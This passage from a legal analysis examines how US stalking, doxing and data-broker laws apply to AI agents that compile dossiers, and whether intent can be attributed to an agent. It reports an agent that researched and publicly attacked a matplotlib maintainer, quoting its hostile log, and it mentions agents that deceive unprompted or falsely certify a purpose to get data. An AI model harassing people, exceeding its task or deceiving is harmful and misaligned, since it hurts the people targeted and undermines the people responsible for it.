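Suppose the former partner tells an agent to report every morning on what the woman has posted, where she seems to have been and whether she has a new address. He opens each report. On day 12 the agent finds her new address on a people-search site. On day 31 he sends her the photograph of her front door. The table applies the federal elements and then the two state laws to each stage.

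| Requirement | Day 1 | Day 30 | After the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate | Only if he already has it, and there may be no proof | The same, though the reports may suggest a motive | Much easier to prove |
| Use of the internet | Met | Met | Met |
| Course of conduct | Probably not met | Probably met, because he kept reading the reports | Met, if the monitoring and the message had the same purpose |
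| Reasonable fear of death or serious injury | Not met | Not met | Depends on their history |
| Substantial emotional distress | Not caused, and hard to call expected | Not caused, but arguably expected | Probably caused, and clearly to be expected |
| California's stalking law | Not met | Not met | Met only if his conduct implies a credible threat and he meant to make her afraid |
| Illinois's stalking law | Probably not met | Arguably met | Probably met |

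If the user typed on day 1 that he wanted the woman to be terrified, that would immediately meet the intent element. He would still probably not be guilty of federal stalking, because he had done only one thing. If he gave no reason, even thirty reports wouldn't show whether he was planning to frighten her or couldn't get over her. The police would also be unlikely to know about him, since only employees of the company that runs the agent would be in a position to notice the reports.

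The message changes how a jury would see the previous month, because it suggests he was collecting the information to use it against her. It also gives her something to report. But he could claim he meant it as a compliment, and a jury might believe him if the breakup was friendly and he stopped when she asked. If he had hit her or had threatened to find her, the same photograph could reasonably make her fear for her life.

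A protection order would strengthen her position. If it barred him from contacting her, the message would probably violate it even without a threat. Two of Dadig's victims had such orders, and prosecutors said that each federal charge involving a violation carried a minimum sentence of a year. The reports before day 31 might also violate an order, depending on its wording. An order that only forbids him to contact her or come near her home doesn't obviously prohibit him from having an agent read what she posts.

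## Which US laws restrict a dossier whatever its purpose?

No American law restricts every dossier, but several restrict some of them without requiring proof that anybody meant harm. An AI company therefore couldn't defend itself under these laws by showing that it wished the subject no harm, as it could against most doxing and stalking claims. New Jersey's Daniel's Law lets judges, police officers and a few others tell companies to stop disclosing their home addresses, and a company that doesn't comply can be liable even if it was careful. Federal law regulates profiles used to choose employees or tenants, and California lets residents make data brokers delete their personal information. These laws still have large gaps, because Daniel's Law protects few people and California's law mostly doesn't cover public information.

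| Law | People protected | What triggers it | Mental state for basic liability | Does it cover public information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's Law (New Jersey) | Judges, prosecutors, police officers, child-protection investigators, and family living with them | A written notice, then ten business days | None | Yes, for home addresses |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (federal) | Everyone | Supplying or using a report for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs, housing and similar matters | Negligence | Yes |
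| Driver's Privacy Protection Act (federal) | People in state motor vehicle records | Obtaining, using or disclosing those records for a purpose that the Act doesn't permit | Knowledge | Only if it came from those records |
| Delete Act (California) | California residents | A request through a state website | None stated | Mostly not |

### Daniel's Law

In July 2020, a lawyer with a grudge against Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, found her home address online. He went to her house posing as a delivery driver, killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and badly wounded her husband (Ciolli, 2026). New Jersey passed Daniel's Law that November.

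The law covers current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, as well as immediate family who live with them. Any of them can send a written notice telling a person or company to stop disclosing their home address or unpublished telephone number. A recipient that is still disclosing the information after ten business days owes actual damages of at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal costs. A court can also order the recipient to stop, and can add punitive damages for wilful or reckless disregard of the law.

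Disclosure has a very broad meaning here. In a 2025 order in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, noted that disclosure includes giving or lending the information, and even keeping it in a database that nobody searches. An agent's private answer to one user would therefore probably count, although it wouldn't under Illinois's doxing law.

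Daniel's Law protects the woman in the running example only if she has held one of these jobs or lives with a close relative who has. If she lived with a husband who was a police officer, for example, she could send notices too.

Much of the litigation comes from Atlas Data Privacy Corp., whose subscribers use its platform to send notices. They pay Atlas a fee and assign it their claims, and Atlas shares any damages with them. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corporation v. Peek You LLC* (2025), a New Jersey Superior Court judge refused to dismiss a suit against PeekYou, a people-search company, that was based on notices from 21,697 people. They did not have to plead actual loss to seek the $1,000. If every claim succeeded, PeekYou would owe about $21.7 million for one violation per person.

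### Liability without fault

The defendants in the main federal case, including people-search firms and the property site Zillow, argue that Daniel's Law violates the First Amendment, partly because it punishes speakers who weren't at fault. In 2024, federal judge Harvey Bartle agreed that strict liability would probably be unconstitutional but avoided the problem by reading a negligence requirement into the law. On appeal, the Third Circuit wasn't sure New Jersey's courts would read it that way, so in September 2025 it asked the state's highest court what mental state, if any, the law requires.

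The data companies then argued that they could be liable without any fault, because a law with no fault requirement would be easier to strike down. Atlas and the state's attorney general, who were defending the law, argued that it required fault.

The companies won that argument in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*. On August 12, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court held unanimously that a claim for actual damages requires no mental state. The court pointed out that the legislature had written "willful or reckless disregard" into the provision on punitive damages, which immediately follows the one on actual damages. In 2022, when legislators added the ten-day limit, they also deleted the original law's requirement that a reasonable person would expect the disclosure to expose someone to harassment or danger.

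The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the attorney general's argument that a company that ignores a notice for ten days must have been negligent, because a careful company might still miss the deadline if many requests arrived at once. The court also declined to rewrite the law to make it constitutional and left the First Amendment question to the federal court.

The ruling may not have doomed Daniel's Law, although experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* thought it probably had. The Third Circuit had noted that the U.S. Supreme Court tends to require a mental state when a law might discourage lawful speech, even speech close to threats or defamation. Daniel's Law might do that, because a company with ten days to process thousands of notices may remove more than it has to. But the Third Circuit judges also suggested that the law could be a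 rare exception, because a company can tell fairly easily whether something is a particular person's home address.

In September, Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reported that the Third Circuit would not halt the exchange of evidence while it considered the First Amendment challenge to Daniel's Law. The challenge was still undecided in late October, when another federal appeals court ruled on a similar law.

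### West Virginia's version

West Virginia copied much of New Jersey's original law but let officials sue for damages without sending a notice first. The provision at issue, Section E, barred anyone from disclosing the home address or unpublished telephone number of a judge, prosecutor, public defender or police officer without written permission. It applied only where a reasonable person would believe the disclosure would expose someone to harassment or danger, as Troutman's *West Virginia's Daniel's Law Held Facially Unconstitutional* (2025) shows. Troutman is a law firm that represents data companies.

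A retired police officer sued several people-search and data companies under Section E. Federal judge Michael Urbanski applied strict scrutiny and struck the section down in August 2025. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, Urbanski could hardly imagine how a site listing people across the country could find everyone who had ever been a police officer in West Virginia. Without a notice, such a site would not know whom to leave out. He also objected that the section had no knowledge requirement.

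The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for West Virginia and four nearby states, upheld his decision on October 27, 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure* that the judges thought the law made data brokers liable in too many circumstances and noted how much it differed from similar laws elsewhere. In that respect, the ruling is less of a threat than it first appears to New Jersey's law, which Urbanski had described as narrowly tailored, mainly because it requires notice.

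The West Virginia case, however, makes a negligence requirement look less useful. The West Virginia law's reasonable-person test was almost identical to the one New Jersey deleted in 2022, which all the parties in the New Jersey case agreed resembled negligence. Liability under the test depended on whether the danger was foreseeable, not on whether the publisher knew that the person was an officer, and the test did not save the law. If New Jersey's law survives, the notice may matter more than any mental-state requirement a court could add.

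Ciolli, who defends these laws, considers First Amendment scrutiny of them unwarranted. *Ex-Law Officer Urges 4th Circ. To Uphold W.Va. Privacy Law* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the retired officer argued on appeal that Section E covered speech "integral" to crime. The man who shot Daniel Anderl did need an address, but most people who look one up are not planning a crime, and Section E applied to the information a site gave all of them.

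### The dilemma about intent

A law restricting dossiers is easier to defend in court if it requires intent to harm, but it may then not cover an AI company that had no such intent. Courts have also struck down laws with an intent requirement, as in *Sheehan* and *Brayshaw*, which concerned the publication of police officers' addresses. A law that requires no mental state applies to an AI agent's output as easily as to a human's, but a court is more likely to strike it down.

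A law can also require knowledge of one fact but not another. Suppose the woman, now married to a police officer, sends a notice to the company that runs an agent, so the company knows that the law protects her. Three weeks later, her former partner asks the agent where she lives and it tells him, but nobody at the company knows at the time that it is disclosing her address. The company would be liable if the law required only knowledge that she was protected, but would have a reasonable defence if the law required a knowing disclosure.

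Atlas's own proposal could have created that defence. Atlas told the New Jersey Supreme Court that a defendant should be liable only for a "knowing and intentional act of disclosure" combined with negligence about its duties. That is easy to prove against a people-search site, which has stored the address and chosen to display it. It is much harder to prove against a company whose agent finds the address on another site and passes it on without any employee reading it.

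A negligence standard would probably suit agents better. A company that ignored the woman's notice would be liable, but one whose good filter missed a strangely formatted address might not be. Negligence may not be enough to satisfy the First Amendment, however. The New Jersey branch of the ACLU, a civil liberties group, argued that Daniel's Law needs a higher standard than negligence.

Another option is to delay damages. At least nine states and the federal government let officials sue only after giving notice, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's extracts. In most of these jurisdictions, the first remedy is a court order, and officials can get damages only if the defendant disobeys it. By then, an AI company could not claim that it didn't know about the address. The drawback is a long delay for an official whose address is already online.

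### How could an agent obey a takedown notice?

Notice and takedown was designed for services that already hold the information. PeekYou, for example, can find the officer's entry and delete it, but an agent that runs a new search for each question may have no entry on her until a user asks.

That doesn't exempt the company from Daniel's Law. After the ten days, it must not "disclose or redisclose" the address or make it available, and deleting a record is only one way to comply. The company would have to keep the notice and check every later answer against it.

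The obvious way to comply is to block the names of protected people, but this would also suppress much information that is lawful to disclose. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake. While the block lasted, it affected every David Mayer. Blocking names in response to thousands of Daniel's Law notices would create many more such cases. The Third Circuit was worried about this kind of overreaction.

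Blocking only the combination of a name and an address would be more precise. The agent could still discuss a police officer's court testimony and give the address of a plumber with the same name. But the company would have to keep a list of the home addresses of people who fear violence, and a leak could endanger them. It could store the addresses in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse but can still be compared. Because this comparison needs an exact match, the software would first have to convert "Flat 2, 14 Elm Street" and "14 Elm St #2" to the same format.

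A filter of this kind fails when the agent identifies the home without writing out its address. The agent might link to a people-search entry, mark the house on a map, or infer the location from a photograph of the front garden. If that counts as making the address available, each failure could cost at least $1,000, however good the filter was.

Notices also have practical limits. An officer must contact each company separately, and the notices to PeekYou included the information that the senders wanted removed. She can't notify someone she doesn't know about, such as a man who runs a downloaded model at home. Sending the first notices to people-search sites might protect her better, since his agent can't find entries that those sites have removed, though it could still find the property deed.

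The reporter would instead complain that a notice can restrict accurate news. In *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), New Jersey's highest court upheld Daniel's Law. A journalist had learned from public records that the city's police director was registered to vote in Cape May, about two hours' drive away. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's extracts, the journalist wanted to report on whether the director was doing his job properly. He could report the distance and the town, but he could not safely publish the street address.

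### When a profile is a consumer report

The landlord's dossier may fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law of 1970, even if every fact in it is public. Whether the Act applies depends on how people use a profile, not on whether they mean harm. A "consumer report" is information from a consumer reporting agency about matters such as a person's finances, character, reputation or way of life. The information counts only if people use it, or are expected to use it, to decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or something similar, including a tenancy. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, usually for a fee, to supply such reports to others.

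A firm that sells a tenant-screening agent fits that description well. It would have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, leave out most negative information more than seven years old, and investigate any entry the subject disputes. If the landlord rejected the woman because of the report, he would have to tell her so and name the firm. She could then discover that the eviction in her dossier belonged to someone else with the same name.

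In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), 8,185 people sought damages under the Act because TransUnion, a major credit bureau, had marked them as possible terrorists or drug traffickers when their first and last names matched entries on a government list. The U.S. Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses pursue the claim about accuracy. The others had the same false alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it. Compiling a false dossier may therefore not be enough for damages in federal court until somebody gives it to someone else.

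The Act is harder to apply to general-purpose agents because it covers only those who assemble information *for the purpose* of supplying consumer reports. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a man lost the chance of a state job after the employer looked him up on Thomson Reuters's research service, which wrongly listed a theft conviction. A federal appeals court held that the company was not a consumer reporting agency, because it had forbidden subscribers to use the service for hiring and had taken steps to enforce the rule. An AI lab whose terms of use forbid tenant screening could try the same defence.

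The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not consider a disclaimer enough on its own. In 2012 the people-search site Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 after the FTC alleged that it had marketed profiles to recruiters. Spokeo had changed its terms to prohibit such uses, but the FTC said it did not stop existing customers. In 2023 two other people-search sites, TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, agreed to pay $5.8 million over similar allegations and claims that they had misled customers about people's criminal records. These cases all ended in settlements, so they are better evidence of what the FTC will pursue than of how a court would rule.

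AI companies could also argue that the user assembles the information and the agent is only a tool. Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, won on that basis in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). Its software had wrongly indicated to lenders that a couple had been through a foreclosure. A federal appeals court held that the lenders assembled the information by using the software, so Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency. The comparison with an agent is imperfect because a lender supplied Fannie Mae's software with specific credit reports, whereas an agent chooses which pages to read, decides which facts are about the subject and writes the result.

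A lawsuit filed in January 2026 could test some of these arguments. Two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for employers. They allege that it uses information from outside their applications and scores each candidate from zero to five. They argue that the resulting profiles are consumer reports, which they had a right to see and correct. Eightfold says it doesn't scrape social media and uses data provided by candidates and its customers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator, moved towards the applicants' position in 2024 with guidance on "background dossiers" for employers, but withdrew it in 2025.

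The Act bars a consumer reporting agency from selling the former partner a report on the woman, because jealousy isn't a permitted purpose. But a people-search site that turns away landlords and employers can argue that it isn't a consumer reporting agency. If that argument succeeds, the Act doesn't stop the site from serving him.

### Driving records

The Driver's Privacy Protection Act is a more direct response to stalking. In 1989 an obsessed fan killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her door in Los Angeles. He had got her address through a private investigator, who obtained it from California's motor vehicle department. Congress passed the Act in 1994. It prohibits obtaining, disclosing or using personal information from motor vehicle records except for listed purposes, such as insurance, legal proceedings and vehicle recalls. Anyone who knowingly violates it can owe the person whose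 information it was at least $2,500, even without proof of intent to harm.

The rule protects information according to its source. An agent may lawfully copy the woman's address from a deed, but not from her driving licence record unless the user has a permitted purpose. An agent that reads only the open web will rarely see such records, but one that can use paid data services might. These services commonly ask customers to select a permitted purpose. If the former partner falsely selects "insurance investigation", he breaks the law. If his agent selects it to get past the form without his knowledge, it will be hard to prove that he acted knowingly.

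This approach has survived First Amendment challenges better than most laws about addresses. In *Dahlstrom v. Sun-Times Media* (2015), a Chicago newspaper published police officers' heights, weights, eye colours and other details from driving records to suggest that the police had rigged an identity parade. The Seventh Circuit let the officers sue. The *Daily Mail* test didn't protect the newspaper, because the officers alleged that it had obtained the details unlawfully. The details also added little to the story, which the newspaper was free to publish without them.

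### Is an AI company a data broker?

California's Delete Act (2023) applies to data brokers, businesses that deal in personal information. A resident can make one request on a state website, and every registered broker must then delete the personal information it holds about her, unless an exemption applies. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process these requests at least every 45 days. They may not sell new information about her afterwards, and they risk fines of $200 a day for each request they ignore.

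A data broker is a business that knowingly collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. The subject of a dossier usually has no relationship with the company whose agent compiled it. Even if she uses that company's chatbot, under California's regulations the company is still a data broker for information about her that it sells but did not collect from her.

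The dispute would be over the word "sells", which under California law includes making information available for money or anything else of value. A firm that charges $100 for a dossier clearly does that. An AI lab that charges a monthly subscription would reply that its customers pay for a general assistant, which they use far more for code and emails than for people's addresses. That argument is reasonable for a general chatbot, but not for a product advertised as a way to find people.

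If a company did count as a broker, it could use the state's method to handle new searches. The website gives brokers scrambled identifiers, such as email addresses and telephone numbers, to compare with their own records. An agent could scramble the identifiers it finds in the same way and drop any that match. It would have more trouble recognising a person if it found only their name and employer.

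Even then, much of the woman's dossier would remain. California's definition of personal information excludes lawfully available government records and information that a business reasonably believes the person or the mass media made public. Her deed, divorce file and public posts would therefore fall outside the Act. The Act would still cover data stolen from her doctor and details she shared only with a restricted group of friends.

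Inferences are the most important part of a dossier that may remain protected. California's attorney general concluded in a 2022 opinion that an inference a business draws to build a profile of someone is personal information, even if it comes from public sources. The opinion concerned a person's right to see what a business holds about her, but the Delete Act uses the same definition of personal information. On that reasoning, the agent could keep the race results but might have to delete its conclusion about when she runs home alone. It can draw the same conclusion again in seconds with a new search, so the ban on selling new information would matter more than the deletion.

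Vermont's 2018 data broker law requires brokers to register and, unusually, also prohibits anyone from acquiring or using brokered personal information to stalk or harass. A former partner who bought the woman's address for that purpose could therefore break the law before he disclosed it or went near her. Whether he did would again depend on his purpose, and on whether the information the agent gave him counts as brokered.

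Newer state laws are not yet settled. New Jersey's data broker law took effect in June 2026, but Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports that regulators postponed registration, and a potentially hefty fee, until spring. They also agreed to consider complaints that the law's ban on selling sensitive data is unclear. Spokeo has challenged a Connecticut law on deleting people's profiles. Any state that orders companies to delete facts found in its own public records can expect the objection that succeeded in *Ostergren*, where Virginia itself still made the same records available.

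## Can intent or purpose be attributed to an AI agent?

An AI agent is not a legal person in the United States, so a prosecutor can't charge it with stalking and the subject of a dossier can't sue it. When a law requires intent, a court must therefore decide whose intent counts. If a man uses an agent to frighten his former partner, his intent counts, and using software doesn't excuse him. Cases are harder when an agent does something harmful that nobody requested. Under existing legal rules, a court may then find that somebody was careless or even reckless, but it can rarely find that anybody intended the harm, which most doxing and stalking laws require.

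Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that in several states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Even then, the woman would have to sue the company, not the software.

### When the user has the intent

Suppose the former partner tells an agent to find the woman's new address and send her a photograph of her front door every Friday, because he wants her to be afraid. The agent does all the searching and sending. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) explains that someone who intends an algorithm to carry out a crime is guilty in the same way as anyone who uses a tool to commit one.

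The doctrine of innocent agency applies the same idea to people. If a poisoner gives a nurse a syringe and she injects the patient without knowing what is in it, the poisoner is the murderer. A broad federal version of this rule covers anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself. It doesn't require the act to be another person's, so it seems to cover someone who acts through software.

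Prosecutors would have more trouble charging him with aiding or abetting the agent. As Ashton notes, an abettor's guilt depends on somebody else's crime, and software can't commit one.

The user's intent must still match what happened. If the former partner wanted to frighten the woman and the agent chose the wording, he would probably be as responsible as if he had hired a person to write to her. But if he asked the agent for her address because he missed her, and the agent wrote to her without being told to, he may never have intended to frighten her.

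### When nobody requested the harm

Now suppose the woman rents the landlord's flat and falls two months behind on the rent. He sets up an agent to recover the money, gives it email and social media accounts, and tells it not to bother him with questions. The agent compiles a dossier on her, finds her running club's online group and posts there that she doesn't pay her debts. She is humiliated and stops running with the club. The landlord, who is both user and operator, learns about the post a week later.

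One way to hold the landlord responsible is to treat him like an employer. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their work, even wrongs the employer didn't order. Gervais and Nay would apply similar reasoning to AI agents, and the standing instructions would define the scope of the work. The landlord gave his agent a broad task, and the post was an attempt to carry it out.

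Applying the employer's rule to AI agents works better for carelessness than for intent. The rule makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong, but if that wrong requires intent, the employee must have had it. The rule also exempts the employer when the employee was pursuing his own ends and didn't intend to serve the employer. It can therefore raise the question of the agent's intent, which it was supposed to avoid.

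If a law doesn't require intent, courts can hold operators responsible without deciding whether intent can be attributed to an AI agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. CIPPIC's *When AI Agents Go Rogue on Your Machine* reports that the tribunal called the airline's attempt to avoid responsibility for the chatbot a "remarkable submission". But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the customer didn't have to show that anyone meant to mislead him.

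A court could also ask what the programmer knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered whether trades between computer programs were valid. A fault had left Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange without outside market data, and the exchange's software closed some traders' positions at about 250 times the going rate. The trading firm B2C2 was on the other side of those trades. B2C2's programmer had set the extreme price months earlier so that the firm's software could keep operating if market data disappeared.

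Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake B2C2 knew or should have known about. According to Ashton, the court considered the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the software, because the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. It asked whether he knew that traders would accept that price only by mistake and had designed the program to exploit this. Quoine lost because it couldn't show that he had.

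The same approach would work against a landlord who wrote a program to publish the name of any tenant 60 days in arrears, because he would have known exactly what it was going to do. It doesn't work against the landlord in the example, who had never heard of the running club when he wrote his instructions. The more an agent works out for itself, the less anyone can infer about a particular act from what its programmer or operator knew beforehand.

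If a property company ran the agent, its lawyers could expect a comparison with corporate crime. Corporations have no minds, but American courts have attributed employees' intentions to them for over a century. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. By that reasoning, the property company might be found to know the risk if one employee knew that the agent posts without approval and another knew that it had embarrassed tenants before.

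But the knowledge comes from people, and combining it doesn't create a purpose that none of them had. If nobody at the company wanted to humiliate the woman, that intent can't be attributed to the company. Gervais and Nay find the comparison instructive but don't think it justifies attributing a guilty mind to a machine. How much it helps against an AI company whose customers misuse its agent is a separate question.

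### Objective standards instead of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law presume AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, instead of looking for a mental state that software doesn't have. The people who design or use the programs would have to take reasonable care, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely. Otherwise, they argue, people could reduce their legal duties by replacing a human with software.

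Ayres and Balkin's proposal fits the landlord's case well. A reasonable person wouldn't give an unsupervised agent a social media account, tell it to recover a debt and then refuse to answer its questions. The proposal also fits a dossier that attributes a namesake's eviction to the woman. They compare a similar example, a chatbot that invents crimes, to a defective product rather than a careless journalist. The developer would then have to test for such errors and reduce them, and a user who published the dossier would have to check it first.

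Ayres and Balkin argue that *Counterman*'s mental-state requirement shouldn't protect AI programs, because it was meant to avoid deterring lawful speech and software doesn't fear prosecution. They accept that people have a right to receive information, but they don't think this right justifies a test based on a mental state that software lacks.

The developer can still be deterred, which weakens this argument. A company that is liable for every foreseeable misuse of an address may refuse to find one for a reporter or somebody serving court papers. Foreseeability is also a poor substitute for intent when millions of people use the same agent. The developer can foresee that a few of them will be stalkers, but it would be strange to conclude that the agent intends harm each time it finds an address.

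Courts also can't simply replace the intent requirement in a criminal statute with reasonable care. English law came close to doing so for murder in *DPP v. Smith* (1961), when the judges held that a person intends the natural consequences of his actions, judged by what a reasonable person would foresee. Ashton notes that this rule didn't last long because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Ayres and Balkin's proposal is more promising for civil claims or new statutes, but a law that restricts true information without requiring intent would face the same constitutional objections as Daniel's Law.

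### Two definitions of machine intent

Some computer scientists have instead tried to define intent in a way that people could test in software. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts with a definition that doesn't mention consciousness. Under this definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome *o* by an action *a* if another action *a′* would have been just as good for the agent, had *a′* also been guaranteed to cause *o*.

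In one example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If something else were certain to destroy the car, he would still need the fire to get the money, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

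The definition also covers instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. A robot that has to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. If the landlord's agent compiles a dossier to help it recover the rent, it intends to compile the dossier, even though the landlord never requested one. The table applies the definition to each result, assuming that the agent planned to shame the woman into paying. The last column applies a broader definition from Ashton.

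| Result | Could the agent have skipped the step if the result were guaranteed? | Intended under Ward and colleagues' definition? | Intended under Ashton's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a dossier on the woman | Yes, it could have skipped the searches | Yes | Yes |
| She is ashamed in front of her club | Yes, it could have skipped the post | Yes | Yes |
| She pays the rent | Yes, it could have skipped the whole plan | Yes | Yes |
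| She becomes afraid and stops running with the club | No, the rent would still be unpaid | No | Yes, if the agent could foresee it |

Ashton's definition of direct intent has four conditions. The agent must have had a choice, been capable of observing or inferring the result, and foreseen that its action could cause that result. It must also have either aimed at the result or had an alternative that it could foresee was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends the second option on the grounds that courts already infer a person's aim from what he chose.

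That option seems too broad for dossiers. An agent can nearly always refuse to disclose an address, and refusing is less likely to frighten anybody than disclosing it. An agent that could foresee some risk of frightening the woman would therefore count as intending her fear, even if it gave her address to somebody delivering court papers.

The narrower definition is closer to the intent the federal stalking statute requires, but it leaves out some results that other laws treat as intended. Someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, even though he knows they almost certainly will. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and it corresponds roughly to knowledge in American law. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) proposes a test for it that doesn't require knowing exactly what the agent's goal is.

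Ward and colleagues also describe how to infer intent from behaviour alone. A researcher could guarantee a result in advance and see whether the agent still takes the step that would have caused it. An operator who has kept the model, the instructions and the logs might be able to rerun an agent this way, which is impossible with a human defendant. The test matches the original definition of intent only if the agent reliably chooses the best action whenever circumstances change, and real agents often don't. The test would therefore provide evidence of an agent's aims but not proof, and a court would still need a legal basis for considering them.

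### Can conduct prove a machine's intent?

Sceptics object that such tests detect only behaviour that resembles intent. The philosopher John Searle argued that any meaning in a computer's internal states comes from the humans who designed it. Gervais and Nay respond that the law doesn't need a machine to have intent of its own, because it already infers and attributes human intent for practical purposes. In the American contract case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who said he had sold his farm as a joke had to honour the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously.

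Criminal courts also infer intent from conduct. In an English murder case that Ashton quotes, the trial judge told the jury that they couldn't "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent and had to judge it from what he did and said and from the circumstances. If a man keeps trying new ways to reach a woman after she blocks him, a jury may conclude that he means to harass her.

Gervais and Nay tested whether an AI agent shows similar persistence. They told it to build a web server with a login system, then created obstacles such as missing software and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials, the agent tried new approaches and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In another experiment, agents with broad instructions to negotiate sometimes used deception without being told to.

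The reply to the sceptics is convincing for contracts, where appearances are often what matters, but weaker for crimes. When a jury infers intent from a defendant's conduct, it concludes that he really had that intent, and he can offer other evidence of what he was thinking. Sceptics argue that software may have no intent for its conduct to reveal. Persistence also shows only that an agent was pursuing some goal, such as building a server, not that it was trying to frighten somebody.

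Gervais and Nay suggest that courts decide whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional by considering how independently it acted, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. They expect the answer to vary between areas of law, so the same conduct could count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a prosecution. They don't want courts to convict machines. For crimes, they would focus on whether the people who deployed the agent knew about a serious risk and ignored it.

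These factors only partly fit an agent that compiles a dossier. The agent may act independently and persistently, but the person it profiles never relied on it and may not know it exists. None of the factors concerns whether the agent was trying to distress that person.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent, apparently without instructions to do so, published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting tool for the Python programming language. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system for autonomous agents. It had submitted a small change to matplotlib's code, for which it had measured a 36% speed improvement.

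Shambaugh closed the submission because the project required a human to be involved in new contributions and he had reserved this task to help new programmers learn, he writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making anyway.

The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work on the project. According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log on the agent's website, the agent found at least seven of his own performance improvements, including one that was 25% faster. It treated this as proof of hypocrisy, wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping, and linked to it under the closed submission. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), a commentary from a Berlin research institute, says the post combined public information about Shambaugh into a portrait of an insecure man protecting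 his influence.

The log's description of this is hostile. One heading is "Counterattack", and a note above the search commands reads "Research the target". The listed lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The log also includes a plan to monitor whether Shambaugh responds.

Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, described the incident the next day and thought the agent was autonomous enough to have responded by itself. Shambaugh later studied the agent's public activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that period and an apology before the end. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

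The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account. The operator said the agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and that they had also told it to set up a website and blog frequently about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they hadn't told it to attack Shambaugh and hadn't read the post before it appeared. When the agent told them about the negative reaction, they replied only "you should act more professional".

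The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, "call things out" and not "stand down" if it was right. It also instructed the agent not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, but added that "everything else is fair game". Because the agent could edit the file, the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. They described the project as a social experiment, but didn't explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

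Nobody has independently confirmed this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* referred more cautiously to an "alleged AI agent" and noted that people had been behind much of the supposedly autonomous activity on a social network for agents.

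### Did anyone intend to harass him?

If the operator's account is true, the best evidence of a hostile purpose is in the agent's log. Under the definition from Ward and colleagues, the agent intended to research Shambaugh because it needed the material for its post. If the post was meant to pressure him into accepting the code, as he believes, the agent also intended to shame him. But the operator had told the agent to blog about its work, and a post about a rejected submission would have satisfied that instruction even if Shambaugh never felt ashamed.

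Both explanations could be true. Ward and colleagues refine their definition of intent to cover actions taken for several reasons, none of which is enough by itself. Their example is someone who donates to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax. The agent may have posted both to pressure Shambaugh and to keep its blog up to date.

The log's warlike language is weaker evidence of intent than it would be if a human had written it. Language models learn from text in which people often describe online quarrels as battles, and an account written afterwards may not show what caused the post. The agent also can't be a defendant, so its apparent aims matter only as evidence about the people behind it.

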